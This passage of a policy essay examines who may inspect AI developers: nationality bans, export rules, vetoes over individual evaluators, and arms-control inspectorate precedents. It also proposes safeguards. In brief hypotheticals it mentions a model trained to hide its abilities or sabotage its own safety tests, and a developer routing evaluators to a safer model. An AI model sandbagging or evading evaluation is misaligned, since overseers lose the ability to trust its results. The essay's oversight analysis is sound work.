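Article 92 of the AI Act could give outsiders much deeper access. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a general-purpose model. They must have expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively, but the Act doesn't require EU nationality. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission selects them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft regulation allowed the Commission to request access to source code and model weights.

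European law can't override American export rules. If Anthropic sent controlled weights to an expert in Brussels, that would be an ordinary export, even if the expert were American. If there were another letter like the one in June, the company could face both a European demand for access and an American ban on providing it.

### Is nationality a good reason to refuse someone?

The strongest security argument against foreign overseers is that their home governments could coerce them. An evaluator could pass every check honestly, and a year later a Chinese intelligence officer could visit their parents in Nanjing and ask for help with a model. In January, eleven US senators called for a ban on Chinese citizens at America's national laboratories, arguing that China's security laws force citizens to assist its intelligence services and that vetting can't overcome the threat of repression across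 borders (*US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026).

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee pressed for restrictions again in June. The news agency IANS (2026), in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*, reports that they cited government data showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. Those visits may have been opportunities for theft, but the figure doesn't measure how many thefts took place.

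China also restricts the movement of its AI specialists, and in September it extended those restrictions to their families, according to *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи* (Antipov, 2026). The policy concerns specialists still in China, but it makes it more plausible that officials would pressure the relatives of someone working abroad.

Citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable, though. The virologist is a US citizen with a brother in Shanghai, while a Chinese evaluator's parents, siblings and children might all live in California. A ban on Chinese citizens would exclude the evaluator and admit the virologist. It also wouldn't stop Americans from selling secrets for money, as Aldrich Ames did. Herbig's database of spies can't be used to determine whether foreigners are more dangerous, because it includes only Americans.

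The China Initiative shows what can happen when officials treat foreign ties as a sign of spying. The Justice Department started it in 2018 to fight economic espionage, and some of its cases involved real spying. But prosecutors also charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Many cases concerned whether academics had disclosed Chinese jobs or grants, rather than stolen secrets. The FBI arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and US citizen, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, after his first trial ended without a verdict.

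The department ended the programme in February 2022. In its review, it found no evidence of racial bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a perception of bias. Vetting could still be useful even though these cases failed, because a vetting officer only has to judge a risk, not prove a crime. That lower standard is also dangerous, because an evaluator whom a developer quietly leaves off a project may never learn the reason and so may be unable to contest it, as Chen and Hu could contest their charges in court.

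Excluding people can also send their expertise to the country the exclusion was meant to protect against. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. One case can't show how often this happens, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* makes the same argument about current rules that exclude researchers because of their affiliations.

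A broad ban on foreign nationals would exclude many people from AI evaluation. Just Security cites a finding that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Chinese researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found signs that more of the best Chinese researchers now choose not to come. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made foreign researchers harder to hire, while China offers them visas and generous grants.

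The risk of coercion justifies asking about relatives and foreign contacts before giving someone access to model weights, but it doesn't justify banning a whole nationality from evaluation. Most evaluation work involves less sensitive material, and a ban would miss many of the people who could be coerced.

### Alternatives to a ban

A developer could assess each person, restrict what some people work on, or put people of different nationalities on the same team.

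| | Effect on coercion | Effect on export rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | Finds ties that a foreign state could exploit | Can support a licence application but can't replace a licence | Can't predict pressure that starts later |
| Restricted tasks | Limits what a coerced person could reveal | Keeps people away from material they would need a licence to see | They can't check evidence they haven't seen |
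| Mixed teams | Makes secret copying harder | None | Can't stop someone from memorising |

The arms regulations provide a precedent for individual assessment. For some transfers of military technology, they let foreign companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of relying on nationality alone. The screening covers regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. Screening shouldn't treat every contact as suspicious, though. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a study showing that Americans and Chinese have collaborated on AI research more often since 2018 than people from any other two countries, so a rule against Chinese co-authors would exclude a large part of the field.

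Software can help find such contacts, but people should interpret them, because an automated search might list a research partnership that ended ten years ago as current. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told C4ISRNET that automated tools are useful for spotting patterns but that human analysts must assess context and intent.

Government help with vetting may become easier to get. In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with AI companies on security, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and give companies only a recommendation. This might ease a conflict with California law, which lets job candidates request a copy of some background reports that employers buy. Evaluators would still need a way to appeal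 the recommendation.

The other two methods work best together. Suppose six evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Three are Americans, one has a green card, and the other two are the Canadian and Chinese evaluators from Berkeley. The first four could ask the model the dangerous questions and grade its answers. The Canadian could join them if the nonprofit obtained a licence or confirmed that it didn't need one.

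The Chinese evaluator could design the scoring method using harmless chemicals, check the statistics and examine how the developer decides whether a model is safe to release. The scores wouldn't reveal how to make anything. The evaluator couldn't read a controlled answer even with an American in the room, because the law treats a supervised disclosure as a release too. The developer would need to log the model's answers as well as its stored files, since a model can produce controlled information that nobody has written down.

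## Should the overseen be able to refuse an individual inspector?

An AI developer should be able to object to an individual inspector, but someone else should decide whether the objection is good enough. Arms control treaties have dealt with this problem for decades, because countries that admit foreign inspectors worry about admitting spies. Several treaties let a country reject an inspector without explaining why.

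### What the treaties allow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its model agreement for these checks, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to get a country's consent before designating anyone as an inspector there. The agency sends the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the country has 30 days to reply. The country can also withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else.

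Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Under the standard text in IAEA (2026), an inspector counts as designated unless the country objects within three months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has a similar rule with a shorter deadline.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, was much stricter about refusals. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that each side could list up to 300 of its own citizens as inspectors. The other side could object to someone only if that person:

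- was under indictment on its territory
- had a criminal conviction
- had been expelled by it before
- had come off the list earlier, at its request, for breaking the inspection rules

| | Must the country give a reason? | What happens if it doesn't reply? | Can it object later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA model agreement | No | The agency still lacks consent | Yes, at any time |
| Additional Protocol | No | Acceptance after three months | Yes, at any time |
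| Chemical Weapons Convention | No, but it may | Acceptance after 30 days | Yes, but not to change the team for an inspection it already knows about |
| New START | Yes, from a fixed list | It had to reply | Yes, for similar listed reasons |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 30 days start when the country acknowledges receiving the list of names. It must do so "immediately", but it could delay the deadline by acknowledging the list late. The Additional Protocol avoids this problem by treating a notice as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail.

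A country could also accept an inspector and then withhold a visa. The Additional Protocol therefore requires countries to issue visas within a month and make them valid for at least a year. AI companies would need a similar rule for issuing laptops, passes and accounts, since making an evaluator wait six weeks for a login has the same effect as refusing them for that time.

The most useful part of the chemical weapons rules is probably the ban on changing the inspection team once the country knows about the inspection. Without it, a country could read the names on the notice, work out from their expertise what the inspectors were looking for, and remove the person most likely to find it. The IAEA also sends names in advance of its ordinary inspections, but its model agreement has no such ban. Even under the chemical weapons rules, a country can object to an inspector between inspections,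 and the objection takes effect after 30 days.

Both organisations can respond to a pattern of refusals. If refusals hamper inspections, the head of the IAEA can take the matter to its 35-country Board of Governors. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to accept enough inspectors for teams to rotate, and the OPCW's director-general must refer a shortage that hampers inspections to the Executive Council. In each case a group of governments then decides what to do, and some may be allies of the country that refused.

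An earlier treaty, START I, made it easier to reject resident monitors than visiting inspectors. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed objections to visiting inspectors only for listed reasons. But each side could reject a monitor, who was stationed at a missile factory for long periods, by finding that person "unacceptable", possibly because someone who stays for months has more chances to spy or recruit. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are more like those monitors than like visiting inspectors, so developers could cite START I to demand the same veto over them. However, resident inspectors at American nuclear plants also stay for years, and the plants cannot veto them.

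New START's short list of reasons for refusing an inspector was easier to accept because each country inspected the other. If Russia had invented charges against American inspectors, the United States could have done the same to Russian ones. AI developers don't inspect their evaluators, so fear of the same treatment wouldn't deter them from inventing reasons to refuse one.

### Iran's refusals in 2023

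On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew the designation of several experienced IAEA inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. They had unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that can turn uranium into fuel for a reactor or a bomb.

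Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of the inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran didn't accuse the inspectors themselves of anything. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that it was "formally permitted" by Iran's agreement with the agency.

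The IAEA's Board could have discussed whether the refusals were impeding inspections. But it took no action against Iran at its meeting that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

The loss of expertise seems to have been serious. A year later the IAEA still called it a "very serious blow" to its work, and Dawn's *IAEA says Iran has offered to cap stock of sensitive uranium* (2024) reported that Iran had barred most of the agency's enrichment experts. It is harder to tell what the agency missed. Other inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment plants, and the public statements don't include an example of a check that failed because an expert was absent.

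In November 2024, Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2024). Later that month, the Board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2024), a resolution that commended the inspectors as professional and impartial and stressed that Iran had to cooperate. Iran doesn't appear to have accepted the four.

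The dispute over individual inspectors soon became much less important. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran hasn't let any inspectors back into the bombed sites since. Another war, which began on 28 February 2026, also included strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

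The IAEA also hasn't been able to inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces military threats, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November.

The chemical weapons rules wouldn't have prevented Iran's 2023 refusals, because they also let a country object between inspections without giving a reason. New START's rules would have, unless Iran had been willing to charge the inspectors with crimes or accuse them of breaking the inspection rules. But limits on refusing individuals help only while a country accepts inspections at all. New START's narrow grounds for objection made no difference after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty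 in February 2023.

### Developers choose the whole team

AI developers have more power over their evaluators than Iran had over the IAEA's inspectors. Iran could reject people the agency proposed, but it couldn't replace the agency with another. OpenAI or Google can choose among several evaluators and decline to renew a contract without saying why. If a developer dislikes one researcher at METR, it can hint that the next contract would be easier to agree on if METR sent someone else.

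Published terms include very little about objections to named staff. The public accounts of METR's arrangement at Anthropic don't explain whether Anthropic could have rejected any of the six people, and the published summaries of the White House accord don't cover the question either. Ordinary consulting contracts often let a client ask for a particular person to be replaced, and some AI evaluation contracts may too. Since developers rarely publish these contracts, outsiders can't tell how often anyone uses such a clause.

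The EU's AI Act gives developers no veto over the independent experts whom the European Commission can appoint, but most evaluation still happens under voluntary contracts.

There is a reasonable argument for letting developers veto individual inspectors. In most cases they don't have to admit evaluators at all, and a company with no say over who read its training plans might admit nobody. The argument is much weaker once a law requires access, because the inspector no longer depends on the company's goodwill.

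Restricting vetoes over individuals would achieve little if developers could still drop the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. AI developers could also voluntarily adopt a disclosure rule from financial auditing. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change, normally within four business days, and disclose certain recent disagreements with the departing auditor. That auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The same duty wouldn't stop an AI developer from dropping a critical evaluator, but it would make it harder to do so quietly.

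### How British regulators handle the choice

British financial regulation lets a company suggest its own reviewer without giving it the final say. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a bank or other financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm.

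The regulator can let the bank propose a reviewer, subject to the regulator's approval, or appoint one itself. The bank pays in both cases. It can point out that a proposed reviewer has a conflict of interest, but it can't block the appointment.

Suppose an AI regulator had the same power and wanted to know whether a developer could detect a model sabotaging its own safety tests. The developer might propose Accenture. The regulator could accept, ask for a team with more experience training models, or appoint METR instead. The developer would keep some influence, because it could propose a competent reviewer it found easy to work with, but it would know that the regulator would probably reject an obviously lenient one.

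The British system has weaknesses too. Many of the reviewers also sell advice to banks and may not want to upset a future client. The system also depends on a regulator that knows enough to recognise a poor choice of reviewer. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI, so copying it there would require a new law.

### Good and bad reasons to object

A developer can have good reasons to refuse a particular inspector, most clearly when that person recently worked for a rival. Someone who left OpenAI's training team two months ago and may go back shouldn't read Google's training plans, however honest they are, because they couldn't forget what they had read. The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would settle most of these cases before anyone had to object.

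A personal dispute can also be a good reason to refuse an evaluator, such as one who is suing the developer or recently divorced the head of its safety team. Public criticism of the company should not count, because a developer that could exclude its critics would end up with evaluators who had never found much wrong with it. The rule should cover only disputes that began before the evaluator was nominated. Otherwise, a developer could sue a nominee over a critical article and then cite the lawsuit as a conflict of interest. New START had a similar weakness, because a country that wanted to keep an inspector out could have its own prosecutors bring charges.

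The third good reason is a security concern specific enough for someone else to check, such as evidence that the evaluator copied files from a previous client. In 2019 Iran withdrew an inspector's accreditation after claiming that she had set off an explosives detector at its Natanz enrichment plant. The IAEA disputed Iran's account, but the claim was about her conduct and could be investigated. When Iran removed inspectors in 2023, it cited "political abuses" by four governments, which was not a claim about anything the inspectors had done.

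Some concerns about an inspector don't justify refusing them completely. In exceptional cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country admit only individual members of an inspection team to certain parts of a site. The country must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withholds from the others is unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI developer could likewise let an inspector who used to work for a rival test the finished model but not see its training methods, while another inspector reads the sensitive documents.

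A veto is also easy to abuse, most obviously by removing the inspectors who know most, as Iran did. A company could veto an expert it had no reason to suspect because it preferred an evaluator who asked easier questions.

Delay can be just as effective. Suppose a developer has 30 days to answer each proposal, and an evaluator proposes five people one at a time. If the developer refuses each one on the last day, it gains 150 days. Even a single 30-day wait could use up the EU code's 20 business days. The evaluator could avoid most of this delay by sending all the names at once, long before it needed them.

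The least visible abuse of a right to refuse inspectors is deterrence. An inspector who hopes to work with the same few companies for ten years may soften a report to avoid being refused later. Their employer may also stop nominating people who have annoyed a developer. The developer's record would then show no refusals, even though the threat of refusal had determined who was nominated.

### Five refusals from a pool of 30

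Suppose a body that checks AI companies has 30 approved evaluators. Five specialise in training systems, the software and methods developers use to build a model. The rest work on cyberattacks, biology, company governance and other subjects. The body wants to know whether a developer trained a model to hide some of its abilities, and at least two specialists have to check each other's work.

Suppose a developer refuses five of 30 proposed inspectors and gives no reasons. It can truthfully announce that it accepted 83% of them. But if the five are the only training specialists, nobody left can do the job properly. The oversight body can propose replacements, as the IAEA would, but that doesn't help if no other specialists are available.

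New START's inspector lists were much less fragile. Each side could name up to 300 people, and an inspection team could have at most ten members. Losing five people would have shrunk a full list by less than 2%, and a country could add up to 30 names each time it changed the list. Few AI evaluators have that many potential replacements.

The pattern of refusals can reveal a problem even if the developer never explains itself. There are 142,506 ways to choose five people from 30. If the developer had chosen at random, the chances would be:

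| Training specialists among the five people refused | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 44% |
| Two | 16% |
| Three or four | 2% |
| All five | 1 in 142,506 |

Removing all five by accident is therefore almost impossible. That doesn't prove bad faith, because honest objections aren't random either. People who understand training systems often learned about them at a rival developer, so they are more likely than governance experts to have a real conflict of interest. But someone should at least ask for reasons when they see a result like this. Nobody could do this calculation if six companies each kept their refusals private.

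### Which safeguards would help?

There are five obvious ways to limit a veto, and each of them stops a different kind of abuse.

| Safeguard | Effect on the five refusals | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The developer has to explain each refusal | Give a vague or invented reason |
| A cap on refusals | Some specialists stay in the pool | Use the permitted refusals on the best ones |
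| A deadline | The refusals come sooner | Refuse everyone on the last day |
| A neutral decision | Weak objections fail | Drag out the case, or influence the decider |
| Automatic acceptance | None, because the developer did reply | Reply with a refusal |

Requiring a developer to give a reason for refusing an inspector is a weak safeguard on its own. American lawyers can remove some potential jurors without explanation, and prosecutors used this power to keep Black people off juries. In Batson v. Kentucky (1986), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to give a race-neutral reason when a defendant presented evidence suggesting discrimination. Nine years later, in Purkett v. Elem, the court held that the reason didn't have to be persuasive or even plausible to count as race-neutral. The prosecutor in that case said he had removed one juror for having long hair and a beard. The judge still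 had the harder task of deciding whether the reason was honest. A developer could just as easily say that an evaluator "raised security concerns".

The effect of a cap on refusals depends on what it counts. If the developer could refuse 10% of the pool, it could remove three of the five training specialists, leaving two, just enough to check each other's work. A limit of one refusal in each specialty would leave four. With an annual limit of two refusals, the developer could remove all five by the third year, unless earlier refusals expired or continued to count towards the limit.

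A deadline works best if evaluators are accepted automatically when no one has refused them by then, since otherwise they still have to wait. This combination would prevent most delays, but it wouldn't have helped any of the inspectors in Iran, because Iran refused them openly.

A neutral decision is the most important of the five because only it tests whether an objection is true. Neither the developer, a committee of its board, nor the evaluator's employer should make the decision. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would hold AI auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation. A small panel within such a body could also hear objections. The panel could read confidential evidence that the developer didn't want to show the evaluator, but it should tell the evaluator enough to respond.

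A workable procedure could combine all five:

1. The evaluator's employer sends the developer its full list of possible staff before any particular review begins.
2. The developer has ten working days to object. If it doesn't reply, everyone on the list is accepted, and their accounts must be ready when the review starts.
3. The developer can refuse one person in each specialty without giving a reason, and that refusal counts against its limit until it expires or the developer withdraws it.
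4. Any other objection needs evidence of a recent job with a rival, an existing personal dispute or a specific security concern. The panel decides within five working days.
5. Once the developer knows who will carry out a review, it can't remove any of them except for misconduct or serious new evidence. In an emergency it can suspend someone's access at once, but the panel has to review the suspension within two days.

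The one free refusal lets a company reject an evaluator for reasons it can't decently give. For example, an employee might have told the company in confidence that the evaluator had harassed them. A company could instead use the refusal to exclude the best specialist, but in the earlier example four others would remain.

Suppose the developer uses its free refusal on one training specialist and objects to the other four. It shows that one of the four left a rival two months ago, and the panel upholds that objection. The developer has only vague worries about the other three, so the panel admits them, which leaves the body with enough specialists to do the review.

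Each year, the panel should also publish the number of refusals by developer and by specialty, without naming the people involved. It shouldn't tell other developers who was refused, because an evaluator who has fallen out with one company may be suitable for the other five. If several companies raised well-founded security concerns about the same person, the body would have reason to reconsider its approval of that person.

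## Can nationals of rival states serve in one inspectorate?

Nationals of rival states already serve together at the IAEA, which employed Americans and Russians throughout much of the Cold War and now employs Chinese staff too. The difficulty is convincing the inspected country that inspectors work for the inspectorate and not for their own governments. Two United Nations bodies that inspected Iraq make a useful comparison because they had nearly the same job but staffed it differently.

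### From borrowed experts to UN employees

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had to start almost immediately and had no staff, so it borrowed nearly all of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, many countries sent their best experts in the early years and less experienced ones later.

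Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. The UN, the US government and former inspectors later confirmed the CIA's involvement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). Scott Ritter, an American and former leading UNSCOM inspector, described a large listening device called "Stephanie" that the Americans smuggled into Baghdad and stored in his office. He said the most sensitive information went to Washington, not UNSCOM. In late 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others until the Americans could return. UNSCOM's inspections ended permanently in December 1998.

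A year later, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
| Who paid them | Mostly their own governments | The UN, from the sale of Iraqi oil |
| Training before inspections | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the rest | Several weeks for everyone |
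| Equipment | Largely lent by governments | Largely bought by UNMOVIC |
| Intelligence | Some went back to governments | Governments could supply it but expect none in return |

The last row comes from the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. The new contracts also changed whom the inspectors had to obey. The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC placed staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could accept experts from governments free of charge only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval. It also trained a reserve list of specialists and gave them short UN contracts when it called them up.

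Governments no longer paid the inspectors under UNMOVIC, but they kept some influence over who was hired. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Include Man With Leadership Role in Sex Fetish Clubs* reported that governments had recommended half of the first 100 inspectors picked. The article was about an American munitions analyst whom the State Department had put forward. The UN considered his private life irrelevant to the job, and he had never hidden it, so it would have given a blackmailer little leverage. But the UN admitted that it had run no background check on him. A spokesman said that people applied from many countries and the UN did not "have the capability to do that", so UNMOVIC had no way of its own to find a spy.

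### Did the change help?

UNMOVIC's team was more mixed. When inspections resumed in November 2002, it had about 270 people from 44 countries, including 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. In its review, UNMOVIC concluded that this mix made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC was assessing itself, so its conclusion deserves some caution.

Better evidence comes from what the inspectors did when their findings embarrassed a powerful member. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States made new claims about Iraqi uranium purchases, mobile germ laboratories and pilotless aircraft. UN inspectors tested and disproved every new piece of evidence before the war, according to a presidential commission's report described by Linzer (2005), in *Panel*. Some of the inspectors were American nuclear experts, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq,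 ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. They worked for the IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections and employed its own staff. So an inspection team can contradict a government's claims even when some of its members are that government's nationals.

UNMOVIC's record doesn't prove that UN contracts made the difference. It inspected Iraq for less than four months while an army gathered on the border, which gave Iraq an unusual reason to cooperate. No one knows whether UNMOVIC was free of spies, either. When Iraq's foreign minister asked Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, for a guarantee, Blix replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated".

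The change also took time and left the inspectorate with less experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and UNMOVIC prepared for more than two years before its first inspection. Recruiting more widely couldn't replace certain skills, because few people have made biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and they come from very few countries. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, since most of the people who have trained frontier models work in the United States or China.

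### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. It is known as ABACC, from its Portuguese and Spanish initials. Both countries had built uranium enrichment plants outside full international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Relations improved after civilians replaced the military governments in the 1980s, and the two presidents toured each other's formerly secret plants.

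Most of these inspectors have permanent jobs in their own country's nuclear bodies and answer to ABACC while on a mission for it. Although this seems riskier than UNSCOM, because every inspector comes from the rival's nuclear programme, it was acceptable because the exposure was mutual, as it was under New START. Either country could answer spying with spying. The two programmes were also at similar stages, so neither country expected to give away much more than it learned.

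Two neighbours that inspect each other could still agree to overlook each other's bombs. The IAEA therefore also inspects Brazil and Argentina, under an agreement that includes their joint inspectorate, ABACC.

Even under this arrangement, inspectors have not been able to see everything. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. As a compromise, Brazil and the agency agreed that the centrifuges would stay behind screens and inspectors could check the pipes and connections around them. Inspectors can work this way because they mainly need to know how much uranium goes in and comes out and how enriched it is, rather than how the centrifuges work.

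ABACC's central idea could carry over to AI. An American inspector in a data centre near Beijing would give China a reason to behave well when a Chinese inspector visited one in Texas. The bargain would be less equal, though, because American models are still somewhat ahead and American companies would have more to lose from the same exposure. The Brazilian and Argentine states also owned most of what they exposed. With AI, a private developer would bear the commercial loss from a leak, while its government got the reassurance. AI also has no good equivalent of weighing uranium, so an inspector may need to see what the company wants to protect in order to tell what a model can do or how the company trained it.

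### How the IAEA recruits

Under the IAEA's founding statute, the "paramount consideration" in hiring is to secure staff of the highest efficiency, technical competence and integrity. The agency must also give due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as wide a range of countries as possible. Geography can therefore influence which qualified candidate gets a job, but it shouldn't justify hiring an unqualified one.

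Some inspections need specialists from particular countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used specialists from countries that already have nuclear weapons to examine bomb designs, as it did in Libya in 2004. They had the expertise, and showing the designs to anyone else would have spread knowledge the agency tries to contain. An AI inspectorate could similarly let only specialists who already have the relevant knowledge examine a model that gives working instructions for a bioweapon.

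IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government. They also may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, even after they leave. Staff see confidential inspection data only if they need it. But the IAEA has no criminal courts. It can discipline or dismiss a current employee and waive that person's legal immunity, after which it depends on some country to prosecute.

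An international inspectorate couldn't vet its staff by requiring an American security clearance. Nearly all its non-American staff would be ineligible, and the clearance tests loyalty to the United States, when inspectors must be loyal to the inspectorate. Other member states would also see the requirement as an American veto over hiring. Accepting every member's clearance would be no better, because a Russian clearance might only show that Russia trusted the inspector to serve Russia.

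The UN employs nationals of rival states, and in the early 1950s American investigators looked for communists among its American staff. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who had refused to answer questions, but the UN's own tribunal ruled against a number of the dismissals. From 1953 the US government ran loyalty checks on Americans who worked for international organisations, until a federal court found the programme unconstitutional in 1986.

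An international contract doesn't remove a government's power over its own nationals. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, during a trip home, and later imprisoned him for bribery. A Chinese AI inspector would know about that case. Many IAEA staff also return to jobs at home after a limited term, so a government can reward or punish them later even if it pays them nothing now.

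### What the AI proposals offer

Published proposals for AI treaties seem to focus far more on chips, cameras and access than on who would carry out inspections. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each check compliance independently. Both would receive declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The draft also includes confidentiality duties for staff and criminal penalties for leaks.

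If the Chinese government is entitled to the report on an American data centre, keeping Chinese nationals off the inspection team protects only the information left out of the report. The negotiators would therefore need to agree on what the report contains before deciding which nationalities can serve on the team. Criminal penalties are also weakest where the United States would most want them, because a Chinese inspector who gave American secrets to the Chinese government could return to China, where the authorities would have no wish to prosecute.

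Other proposals would limit what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests confining visits to the largest computing clusters and, for example, checking for tampering with remote monitors only on randomly chosen chips or racks. The measures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) include security cameras, satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters. They also include an IAEA practice of checking a building against its design, so that nobody can hide chips in a secret room.

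Better technology might eventually make much of this unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often take their place. Until those tools exist, a treaty would depend on whether each side could tolerate the other's inspectors.

No government has agreed to anything like a joint AI inspectorate with a rival state. In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before November's meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two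 sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Exchanging test methods doesn't require either country to admit an inspector, though it might help them agree on what an inspector should look for.

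### Musk's plan for rivals to test each other

In September, Elon Musk proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release. American and Chinese companies could both take part, and the scheme would not need a treaty. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people in the field thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

*马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese account by 李, describes Musk's proposal that a company let its competitors query a new model through an online interface and each run their own safety tests. Musk thinks developers overlook their own mistakes, much as writers miss errors in their own manuscripts, and that a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer. If a competitor tried to steal technology, for example by distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), the attempt should be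 visible in the logs.

Nationals of rival states have skills that an inspectorate would struggle to recruit, and they can test models through an interface without entering the building or having access to the weights. The tests would be useful even if nobody knew every tester's nationality, although the US government could demand a licence for foreign access, as it did with Anthropic in June.

A million suspicious queries are easier to detect in logs than 500 clever ones. Even tests run honestly would show a competitor what model was coming and what it did well. Musk's company would also get an early look at its rivals' models.

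The developer could also cheat by connecting the interface to a safer version of the model, or by leaving out a stronger one that it used only internally. Competitors' verdicts would be hard to trust, since a rival gains from delaying a release, and two companies could agree to pass each other's models. A neutral body could reduce these problems by running the interface, checking which model was behind it and repeating any test that found a serious danger, but it would need trustworthy staff of its own.

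### A Chinese inspector in Texas

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power anyone uses to train a single model. An American company declares that it uses its data centre in Texas, which has 1,000 racks of AI chips, only to answer customers' questions and not to train models. A Chinese engineer and five inspectors from the United States, Brazil, India, Kenya and Switzerland arrive to check. The company wants to protect its model weights, its training methods and the way it connects its chips. China wants to know whether the company is secretly training a model.

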